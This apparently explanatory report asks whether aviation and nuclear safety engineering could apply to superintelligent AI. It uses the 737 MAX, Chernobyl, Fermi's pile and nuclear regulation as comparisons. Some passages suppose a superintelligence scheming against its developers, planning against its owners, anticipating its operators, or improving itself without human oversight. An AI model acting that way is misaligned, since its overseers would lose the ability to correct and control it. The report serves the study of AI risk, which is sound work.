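# Can existing safety engineering be applied to artificial superintelligence?

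## What is safety engineering, and why is its use for superintelligence disputed?

Safety engineering is the discipline of identifying how a system could cause harm, then designing, testing and operating it so that harm is acceptably unlikely. It developed around machines whose failures can kill people, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026. Researchers disagree about whether safety engineering's methods would work on ASI or depend on knowledge that engineers have about aircraft but lack about AI.

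The word "superintelligence" has no settled meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, a definition quoted in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also counts systems that only match the best humans across important domains. Some writers use the word for systems that excel in a single field, such as cybersecurity. The dispute over safety engineering is mostly about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

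In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. An airliner in a steep dive is in a hazardous state, and the harm that follows depends on how close it is to the ground. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people or cause other serious damage.

Engineers define "safety" more narrowly than most people who write about AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024) use it for the harm a system may do to its environment, and "security" for the harm the environment may do to the system. Both have spent decades on the assurance of critical software, and they describe themselves as outsiders to AI. By their definition, nobody can judge a component safe by itself, because the hazards lie in the environment where people use it.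 The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies the same principle when it certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but examines software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane.

### The eight steps

Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the traditional way of building a critical system to eight steps, and illustrate several of them with an aircraft autopilot.

1. Environment. Engineers describe the world in which the autopilot will work: the airplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each kind of sensor fails, and the other systems and people involved. Those people are trained pilots, which simplifies matters a good deal.
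2. System requirements. These state what the autopilot must do, in terms of its effects on that world. In altitude-hold mode, for example, it must keep the airplane's altitude within a certain range. How it does so remains open at this stage.
3. Hazard analysis. The engineers look for circumstances in which the requirements and the environment together could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it. In the nuclear industry they bound this search with a "design basis", a set of worst cases that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami.
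4. Safety requirements. These constrain the system requirements and set tolerable failure rates. They also call for defence in depth, meaning several safeguards arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. In civil aviation no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
5. Requirements validation. The engineers check that the safety requirements really would remove or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own: a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay may fail, and somebody has to consider what happens then. So the team goes round again until nothing new turns up.
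6. System specification. This describes how the autopilot will work. Engineers who come across a new danger while writing it report the danger to the systems engineers, who may reopen the earlier steps.
7. Implementation and verification. The team builds the autopilot and establishes that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. For aircraft software this mainly means reviewing code, analysing it with automated tools and testing it. Mathematical proof plays a small part.
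8. Assurance case. A structured argument, often called a safety case, sets out why all of this suffices, and the authorities use it to decide whether the airplane may enter service.

Validation means checking that a system's requirements are the right ones, and verification means checking that the system meets them. An autopilot can pass verification and still be dangerous if its requirements left something out.

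The tolerable failure rates are very low. For the worst failures in aviation, Bloomfield and Rushby give a probability below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to accumulate a billion hours, so no manufacturer can demonstrate such a rate by test flights alone. Confidence has to come largely from knowing how the system works, which is why the process has so many steps before anyone tests the finished product.

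### Where the process fails

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of failed verification, although the industry's verification methods are slow and fairly elementary. They attribute all the failures to requirements validation, specifically to mistakes about the environment, the hazards or the requirements themselves, sometimes with wider institutional failures as an underlying cause. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a typical but egregious example.

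Boeing had fitted larger engines to an existing design. Its tests showed that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing addressed this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The airplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one.

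On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements but not the last few, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

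Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and rated this hazard "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT (2019), a "major" rating did not require Boeing to trace the effects of each possible component failure or to give MCAS a second sensor. The rating depended on the assumption that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds.

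Boeing had tested that assumption, but without simulating the false sensor reading that would set off MCAS in practice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), describes how Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, distractions that the simulator pilots did not face.

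The assumption was somewhat plausible. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same airplane, eventually switched off the electric trim, and flew on to their destination. But it took them several activations to work out what was happening, and the safety assessment had relied on a correct and timely response.

KNKT concluded that the single-sensor design "met all certification requirements". So MCAS was mostly working as specified when it brought the airplanes down. Boeing later changed the specification so that the software now compares the two sensors, does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and acts only once for each episode of high readings.

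The case is slightly more complicated than Bloomfield and Rushby's summary suggests. The FAA-certified design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work in the Lion Air airplane, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the model entered service. This was a failure of verification, and KNKT lists it among nine contributing factors. It did not cause the dive, but it made the fault harder to diagnose for the pilots and for the mechanics who had worked on the airplane earlier. KNKT also found that Boeing had not submitted required documents, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about a design change. Every step in the list depends on somebody checking, but none covers a regulator who lacks the required documents.

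Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018) describe a similar case, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a newer method of hazard analysis. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software shut the engines down while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas stress that no component had failed.

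How far such cases generalise is a matter of judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby give no accident count to support their claim about modern aircraft, and Leveson and Thomas choose examples that favour their method. Still, both pairs are experienced engineers, and although they recommend different methods, they agree that the main weakness is people failing to foresee the conditions a system will meet and therefore specifying the wrong requirements.

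### What changes when the system is learned

Bloomfield and Rushby see two difficulties in applying the eight steps to AI. Machine learning complicates specification and verification, and the generality of today's large models complicates all the earlier steps.

Developers build a machine-learning system by running a training process that adjusts a very large number of numerical values until the system's outputs score well. They do not write its rules, and nobody ends up with a description of how it works. This makes an engineering specification hard to write, so there is little to verify the finished system against. Verifying an autopilot depends on understanding how its software behaves in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby say is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

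Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who once worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, gives an example of that understanding in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and an instrument for a probe that would fly through the sun's corona. They had models that related the tolerances of individual parts to the performance of the whole device. They designed their tests to produce large amounts of data as well as a pass or fail, and compared the data with the models' predictions. Even when a device passed, a reading that didn't match the predictions would reveal something the engineers had left out.

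Nobody has a comparable model of a large AI system. Developers therefore examine it from outside, using random tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such methods "deliver very low confidence" by the standards of critical systems. The methods lack a theory for turning measured results into useful claims about how the system will behave in service.

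Generality is a difficulty for foundation models, which are large models that developers train for no single purpose and that others build into many products. The maker of an autopilot knows which airplane it will fly, but the maker of a foundation model cannot know whether a customer will use it to tutor a child or to help run a chemical plant, and those uses have almost no hazards in common. Without a definite environment, it is difficult to state requirements, analyse hazards, set safety requirements or validate them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies that build the applications must do this work. They recommend that the model's developer examine a range of representative uses in detail, instead of considering only the worst imaginable ones.

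*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases for the most capable AI models, finds it unclear which hazardous events developers should identify in a hazard analysis. One of its examples is goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers give a system differs from what they want. Writers on AI agree that this is a hazard, but they have not settled whether it is one in any system or only in one that is also superintelligent and scheming against its developers.

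A general-purpose learned model faces both difficulties at once. That leaves only the assurance case, which is an argument about the other seven steps and cannot be stronger than they are. Counting the affected steps understates the problem, because verification, which the aircraft industry does dependably, becomes hard, and requirements validation, where that industry already makes mistakes, becomes harder. Bloomfield and Rushby were writing about present AI and its near successors, so extending the point to a superintelligence assumes that it too would be a learned, general-purpose system, as today's most capable models all are.

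At the end of 2024, AI developers had hardly begun this kind of work. Bloomfield and Rushby reviewed safety frameworks from companies and governments and found that they used red-teaming to find problems and further training of the model to fix them. They compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse, because the fix depended on the same component that nobody could vouch for. They named one exception, a research proposal called "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. By their count, it covers three of the eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they consider the most important and the most prone to failure.

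### The dispute

None of this settles whether safety engineering is unsuited to superintelligence or whether AI developers have just not used it, and people who take the danger equally seriously disagree about the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the book's online supplement, they grant that some features of AI could make it easier to manage than a nuclear power plant, but they expect it to be much harder overall. They write that analogies with earlier technologies "only apply in narrow ways" and that "there is no established playbook for ASI". A playbook here means a set of methods, standards and institutions that a field's practitioners know to work. Aviation has one, but two Boeing 737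 MAX airliners still crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view. In a 2021 Twitter post, which Byrnes quotes, he counted himself among those who worry that AI could cause human extinction, but said that most of them would reject his ideas about preventing it. He thought that safety practices common in other engineering professions would be enough to "get there", and called the wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" ever made by a group of otherwise very smart people. In 2022 he added that the field's most important task was to write a detailed specification. Achiam later led OpenAI's mission alignment team, and became the company's chief futurist when it disbanded the team, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. He has since left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI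 sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The two positions conflict less directly than their tone suggests. Achiam could accept that no playbook for superintelligence exists today without conceding anything, since a field with no methods of its own has every reason to borrow them. The two sides disagree about how many of the borrowed methods would still work, and about what to do if too few would.

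There are four answers, and a person can hold more than one. Achiam would apply the old methods properly, believing that they are sufficient and that AI developers have neglected them. Bloomfield and Rushby would adapt them, keeping all eight steps but surrounding the AI with independent safeguards and developing better theories of what its test results mean. Byrnes regards the old methods as the minimum standard, but thinks nobody can meet it for a human-level or superhuman AI without a science of such systems that does not yet exist. The fourth answer is not to build the system, at least for now, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a way to get governments to commit to this.

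## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons and reactors hold?

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may be thinking of weapons, reactors or regulation. A nuclear weapon does enormous damage when somebody uses it, so if superintelligence resembles a bomb, the main problem is who may have one. A power reactor does useful work fairly close to a dangerous condition, and its operators have to keep it out of that condition for decades. If superintelligence resembles a reactor, the main problem is keeping it stable. Nuclear regulation includes the inspectors, treaties and liability laws that grew up around weapons and reactors, and governments could borrow from it even if AI resembled neither.

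### Weapons

In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ten reasons why superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Some would apply to any superintelligence, others describe the AI industry and its critics in 2025, and in one they assume the conclusion their book argues for.

Four differences concern what the technology can do without its owners. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, and they do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make plans. Superintelligence is smarter than people by definition. It could almost certainly copy itself, because a trained AI model is a file, although each copy would need suitable chips to run. Current AI models can already make and carry out plans with many steps. It is harder to judge whether a superintelligence could improve itself or would plan against its owners. But the ability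 to plan is already a large difference for safety engineers, because people who design locks for warheads guard against thieves, accidents and rogue officers, but not against plans made by the warhead itself.

Two of the differences that Yudkowsky and Soares list concern production and spread. Building one nuclear weapon does not let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later, and no venture-backed companies are multiplying the world's stockpile tenfold every year. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify which AI quantity grows tenfold, so the second comparison is loose. Klyman and Piliero (2024), who criticize the nuclear analogy in *AI and the A-bomb*, support the point about copying. They argue that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, whereas intelligence agencies can usually notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders. They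 also count 51 notable machine-learning models that companies built in 2023, and only two that governments built.

Klyman and Piliero find one fortunate similarity, which is that few countries can supply the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb or the advanced chips needed for an advanced AI model. This gives governments some control over who builds a leading model, but less control over a finished model that somebody has stolen or published.

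Another item is that weapon designers can predict a bomb's approximate yield, or explosive power, before it is built, and that physicists had considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere before the first test. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give a counterexample in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page of the book's supplement. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, had three times the expected yield because the designers had wrongly treated lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in its fuel, as inert.

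AI developers can make some forecasts too. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) notes that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources its developers put in, still predict that performance with reasonable accuracy. But developers can't use a forecast of average performance to determine which dangerous abilities a model will have or what it will aim at. The weapon designers therefore understood their devices better than AI developers understand their models, though the difference is one of degree. The weapon designers could identify afterwards the one nuclear reaction they had left out, while AI developers often can't explain a surprise in that way.

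The last three items concern the stakes and how people see them. The first is that most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild. This is the item that assumes its conclusion, since it marks a difference only if superintelligence would leave no survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that everyone agrees nuclear weapons kill people and that world leaders work hard to avoid nuclear war, while AI experts disagree with one another. This is fair, but opinions can change. Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. So the agreement about nuclear weapons exists partly because they had already destroyed two cities.

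Yudkowsky and Soares also describe two ways AI might be easier to manage than a nuclear power plant. One is that AI could help with alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. They expect little from this because nobody has a good way to evaluate proposed solutions, so the AI would already have to be very capable and very well aligned. But if people can check such work more easily than they can do it, an AI that nobody fully trusts could still be useful.

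The other advantage is that people who knew exactly what they were doing could make many choices about how an AI thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody is anywhere near that level of understanding. Reactor engineers also have more choice than this contrast suggests.

### Reactors

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron hits a uranium nucleus and splits it, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Below 1, the reaction dies away. At exactly 1 it holds steady, and physicists call the reactor "critical". Above 1, it grows exponentially. Power is proportional to the number of neutrons, so if a generation lasts l seconds, the power P after t seconds is:

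P(t) = P(0) × e^((k − 1)t / l)

*Overview of Nuclear Reactor Physics and Kinetics* (Nio, 2025), a lecture for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, gives an example with a multiplication factor k of 1.001 and a neutron generation time l of 0.0001 seconds. Power then grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, every second, so a reactor running at 1 megawatt would reach 22,000 megawatts one second later if nothing intervened. The result is sensitive to the generation time. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, uses the same k with a neutron lifetime of 0.00021 seconds, and the growth in one second drops to 117-fold, which is still too fast for any operator to control.

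Real reactors are controllable because a few of the neutrons are released late. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from radioactive fragments of the split nuclei, which take around 13 seconds on average to release them. The rest are "prompt" neutrons. When k is 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone multiply by only about 0.9945 per generation, so sustained growth depends on the delayed ones. In Nio's calculation, the power jumps by 18% within a fraction of a second and then takes 69 seconds for each further increase by a factor of e (about 2.7). At that rate, the 22,000-fold growth takes more than 11 minutes. With the simpler approximation in the BYU notes, it takes nearly 14 minutes.

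This protection disappears when k passes about 1.0065. Prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction by themselves, a condition called prompt criticality, and the power can again multiply within a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to illustrate how narrow a margin can be, because a reactor must reach k = 1 to be useful and explodes when k is about 0.65% higher.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is an example of how people can work safely close to a runaway chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It had no containment building, and high-school dropouts had done much of the stacking. Fermi announced in advance which movement of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. He took k, the neutron multiplication factor, to 1.0006, let the radioactivity double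 every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, and shut the pile down. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Fermi's understanding for the outcome, and think that inspectors and rulebooks would have been little help without it. They don't claim that the experiment was completely responsible, since a surprise like the one at Castle Bravo could have left a "Chicago Exclusion Zone".

They have also argued that learning to read some of an AI's mind isn't a plan for aligning it, just as learning what goes on inside atoms isn't a plan for a reactor that doesn't melt down. The blog Bayesian Investor calls that analogy misleading and attributes it to probably mistaken beliefs about which innovations safety requires. The Chicago story partly supports this criticism, because although knowledge of what goes on inside atoms wasn't itself a plan, it was most of what Fermi had, and nobody could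 have made a plan without it.

The 0.65% margin also depends on the fuel. The BYU notes give a delayed fraction of only 0.2% for plutonium-239, which builds up in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. And prompt criticality doesn't always end in an explosion. According to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately push them past prompt criticality to produce a brief pulse of power. They can do this because the fuel weakens the chain reaction as it heats up, so the pulse ends by itself. Although the engineers didn't choose how neutrons behave, they chose a design in which heat damps the reaction rather than feeding it.

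### Chernobyl

The designers of the Chernobyl reactors made a worse choice. Graphite in the core slowed the neutrons, which helped them split uranium, while water carried heat away and absorbed some neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so k rose, the core got hotter and more water boiled. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient. According to SuperSummary's guide to *Midnight in Chernobyl*, Adam Higginbotham's history of the accident, at least one scientist at the Soviet Union's leading nuclear institute warned during development that this effect made the reactor too dangerous, but the scientist's superiors dismissed the warning.

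The accident began as a safety test. According to a bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the plant had started up reactor 4 before the end of 1983 to meet a production deadline, and had skipped some of the commissioning tests. That left a problem with backup power unsolved. In a power cut, the diesel generators needed more than 60 seconds to reach full speed, which was too long for the core to go without cooling. The engineers were testing whether the turbine, as it spun down, could drive the water pumps until the generators were ready.

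On the night of 26 April 1986, the reactor's power fell far below the level planned for the test. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, accumulated in the core, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to keep the reactor going. This left them very little with which to stop a surge. When the test began, the turbine and the pumps slowed, and more water turned to steam. After 36 seconds, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. But the control rods had graphite sections that displaced water as they moved in, which briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The power surged, by most reconstructions past prompt criticality, and explosions destroyed the reactor.

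Almost all of the decisions that led to the Chernobyl disaster were reasonable, and even the questionable ones were normal for Soviet industry, according to The Frumious Consortium's *Chernobyl by Serhii Plokhy* (2023), a review of another history. Each decision reduced the margin for error. "Margin" here means more than the 0.65%. The delayed neutrons were present all along, but the designers and operators had removed, one after another, the things that keep a reactor within the range where delayed neutrons help.

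So Chernobyl complicates the lesson from Fermi's pile. Somebody did understand the void coefficient, and the Soviet Union built the reactors anyway.

The nuclear industry survived the Chernobyl accident and went on to improve its designs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits the accident with prompting the creation of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which operators share practices and review one another's plants. Carnegie also notes that newer reactors have passive safety features, which rely on the laws of physics instead of human intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone would be able to learn from a failed superintelligence in this way.

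### What would correspond to this in AI?

The book's general lesson from Chernobyl, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *Book Review* (2025), is that engineers are in trouble when they face fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would combine all four problems, though the evidence differs a good deal from problem to problem.

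Speed is the easiest to find in present systems. An AI agent can take many steps before its supervisor has read about the first one, so people can't review everything it does at that pace. But the book is also concerned with how fast AI capabilities might grow, and that growth is still subject to long delays. Training runs take weeks or months, chip factories take years, and people still make many of the decisions. These delays slow AI development roughly as delayed neutrons slow changes in a reactor's power. One important difference is that AI companies are working hard to shorten all of these delays, whereas the fraction of delayed neutrons from uranium-235 is a constant of nature.

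The case for a narrow margin is much weaker. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, notes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nuclear scientists know the exact multiplication rate at which a reaction grows out of control, while nobody knows where the corresponding line is for AI. He takes this as a reason to think superintelligence is a harder problem than reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument through an invented dialogue about mysterious warm bricks, in which one character says that scientists who can't agree on where the threshold lies should stop piling up bricks. That is a good argument for caution, but it isn't evidence that the margin is narrow. The gap between a very useful AI and an uncontrollable one could be large or small, or there might be no single quantity that measures it. An unknown margin calls for a different response from a narrow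 one, because operators with good instruments can stay inside a narrow margin but don't know which instrument to watch when the margin is unknown.

Self-amplification is the closest structural match between the two cases. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter one, which could build a smarter one still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to build better AI. These returns play a role similar to k. Progress accelerates if each round of improvement makes a larger one possible, and tails off if each allows only a smaller one. The analogy isn't perfect, because the returns could change at every step as easy improvements run out or a smarter AI finds new ones. The book concedes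 that the process would eventually reach physical limits, and that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to start it.

Developers already use AI to help build AI, so a feedback loop exists. It can speed up research without sustaining itself, just as a reactor whose multiplication factor k is below 1 still amplifies a steady source of neutrons, by a factor of 1/(1 − k). The neutron level settles at double what it would be without multiplication when k is 0.5, and at ten times when k is 0.9. A measured speed-up in AI research could therefore come from a loop that would stop without people feeding it, or from one that has begun to sustain itself. Makrehchi proposes to distinguish the two by testing whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. A loop that falls short of this offers little reassurance, because a reactor at 0.9 needs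 only a modest increase to reach 0.99, where the amplification is a hundredfold, and only slightly more to become critical.

Large AI models are certainly complex, since nobody can trace how their billions of numbers produce their behaviour, but this doesn't necessarily make them dangerous. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse a lack of complete understanding with a lack of control. It points out that people grew food for millennia without biochemistry, and that complex systems can be robust and correct themselves. These points are correct, and a TRIGA reactor is an example of a complicated system whose feedback makes it safer. But farmers learned from a very large number of failed harvests, none of which ended farming. The argument applies to superintelligence only if a superintelligence's failures would also stay small enough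 to learn from, which is the point in dispute.

Unlike a reactor, a superintelligent system could anticipate what its operators will do. Chernobyl's instruments could mislead people, but the reactor core had no goals that depended on what the operators believed.

### Regulation

The comparison with nuclear regulation can hold even if AI doesn't behave like uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Some study the 1940s, when scientists and politicians first tried to control atomic energy. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, international institutions, or domestic safety regulation.

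The work on domestic regulation comes closest to safety engineering. Several researchers take the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as models for an AI regulator, and recommend a single body with a clear mandate, its own technical experts and the power to monitor development as well as use. They borrow the principle of "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that they keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. They also borrow incident reporting and rules that make the operator liable for an accident, often up to a cap and with compulsory insurance.

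Hatz describes this part of the literature as quite optimistic. Some of the optimism seems justified, because a government could require AI companies to report incidents without knowing how their models work. Affirmative safety is more demanding. A regulator can hold a nuclear plant to a risk threshold because engineers can use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident from the chances of smaller failures. Without an equivalent method for AI, a developer could satisfy the rule with a risk estimate that means very little.

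The best-known international proposal is an "IAEA for AI", but most studies that consider it stress its limitations. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, AI develops faster than institutions respond, and private companies lead the work. Governments also don't agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Many researchers therefore propose controlling AI chips much as governments control fissile material. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues on the limits of this approach: chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of a trained model. Baker, another researcher in the review, thinks, however, that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early.

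Early failures to control nuclear technology also offer lessons for AI. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The study also argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. In another study, Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that developers shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they reach powerful AI. He argues that even with the security of Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak, and rivals would follow too closely to leave much time.

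Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities. Their most important objection is that peaceful and military uses can be separated in nuclear technology but not in AI. A country can run a power reactor without making bomb-grade uranium, but an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist design a nerve agent. The nuclear distinction is somewhat less sharp than they suggest, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, but inspectors can measure the level of enrichment. Klyman and Piliero would rather restrain behaviour than technology. They cite the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited dangerous manoeuvres without restricting the ships themselves. This approach makes sense for AI that governments control and might misuse, but it would do little to restrain a superintelligence that no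 government controls.

Hatz replies to such critics that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. She argues that nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. The defence is reasonable, but her selection of sources favours it. Her review covers works written to derive lessons for AI from nuclear history, and leaves out those that discuss the analogy but don't engage enough with a nuclear case or don't make recommendations. Researchers who had decided the comparison was worthless would mostly not have written works that met these criteria.

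### Which parts hold

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds for the scale of the possible harm and for the control of scarce materials, and it is a reasonable source of ideas about treaties. Because a warhead has no plans of its own, the comparison gives almost no guidance on how to make a superintelligence safe.

For engineering, reactors are a better comparison than weapons, mainly because they show what people need to run a self-amplifying process safely. Fermi could measure the neutron multiplication factor, k, and knew the value at which the danger began. Delayed neutrons gave him time to react, and later designers added feedback that weakens the reaction as it heats. AI developers also have some time to react, but they are shortening it, and they have no agreed quantity to measure and no known threshold. This doesn't prove that a superintelligence would run away, but it makes the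 nuclear industry's record poor evidence that one could be kept under control, because that record depends on measurements nobody can yet make for AI.

Regulation transfers most easily where it depends least on those measurements, as with incident reporting, independent inspection and chip tracking. Governments could adopt all three now, but a regulator would still have to decide what an AI developer must demonstrate before going ahead.

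## Could AI become safe in the way that flying did?

Aviation regulators settled long ago what a manufacturer must show before an airliner may carry passengers, and airliners are now extremely safe. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a United States figure of roughly one fatal accident a year over the last two decades, or one per 20 million flight hours.

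Barak notes that aviation deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. Whether AI could become safer in the same way, and how quickly, depends on what caused that fall.

### What made airliners safe

When an airliner has a fatal accident, investigators try to establish what failed and why. In 2018 a fan blade broke off in the engine of a Southwest Airlines 737, and a passenger died. The NTSB traced the break to a fatigue crack at the blade's root. The metal was the specified titanium alloy, with no defect where the crack began, and the crack had started close to where engineers had predicted the greatest stress. The blade broke after 32,636 flight cycles. A similar blade had failed in 2016 after 38,152, and inspectors found 15 more cracked blades, which had averaged about 33,000. The industry therefore knew which part to inspect and at roughly what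 age.

Fatal accidents are now too rare to teach the airline industry very much, so airlines also collect reports of near misses. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, discusses this practice in *Book Review Close Calls*, an LSE review of Carl Macrae's study of airline safety. He points out that organisations run out of accidents as they become safer, and have to learn from the ones they avoided by luck.

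A manufacturer can't wait for a new airplane's accident record, so certification relies on tests of the parts and on calculation. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes the basic calculation. Suppose a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and a second, identical part can do the same job. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in 100 million. Engineers infer this figure from the failure rate of a single part, which they can measure in a laboratory.

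Manufacturers have also been slow to change their designs. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes how they delayed or abandoned new materials, architectures and technologies that promised large commercial advantages, and kept building a type of airplane they already knew well.

### Downer's argument

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that certification can't deserve much of the credit for making flying safe, because tests and calculations can't establish reliability as high as an airliner's. Most people would probably give it that credit.

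To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to anticipate the circumstances that arise about once in 10,000 hours. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they must also anticipate circumstances ten times rarer, and so on for each further tenfold improvement. Downer estimates from the accident record that the critical systems of airliners go more than a billion hours between failures. (Fatal accidents are more frequent, at one every 20 million hours, because they have many other causes.) At a billion hours between failures, something that nobody thought to test is almost certain to matter. Engineers can't establish such reliability by calculation either, because the calculation is valid only if duplicate parts fail independently. Even a very slight tendency to fail together would ruin the result, and that tendency is no easier to measure than the failure rate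 itself.

Downer calls a failure a "rational accident" when it follows from a reasonable but mistaken engineering belief. His main example in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988.

On Downer's account, airliners became reliable because the industry kept investigating such surprises and building nearly the same airplane, so the lessons of one failure still applied to the next model. The calculations for a new airliner are accurate mainly because it closely resembles older ones that have accumulated billions of flight hours. Downer doesn't expect this to work for nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build up a service record that could confirm the calculations, even over decades. He makes a similar point about Concorde, a radically new design that flew in very small numbers.

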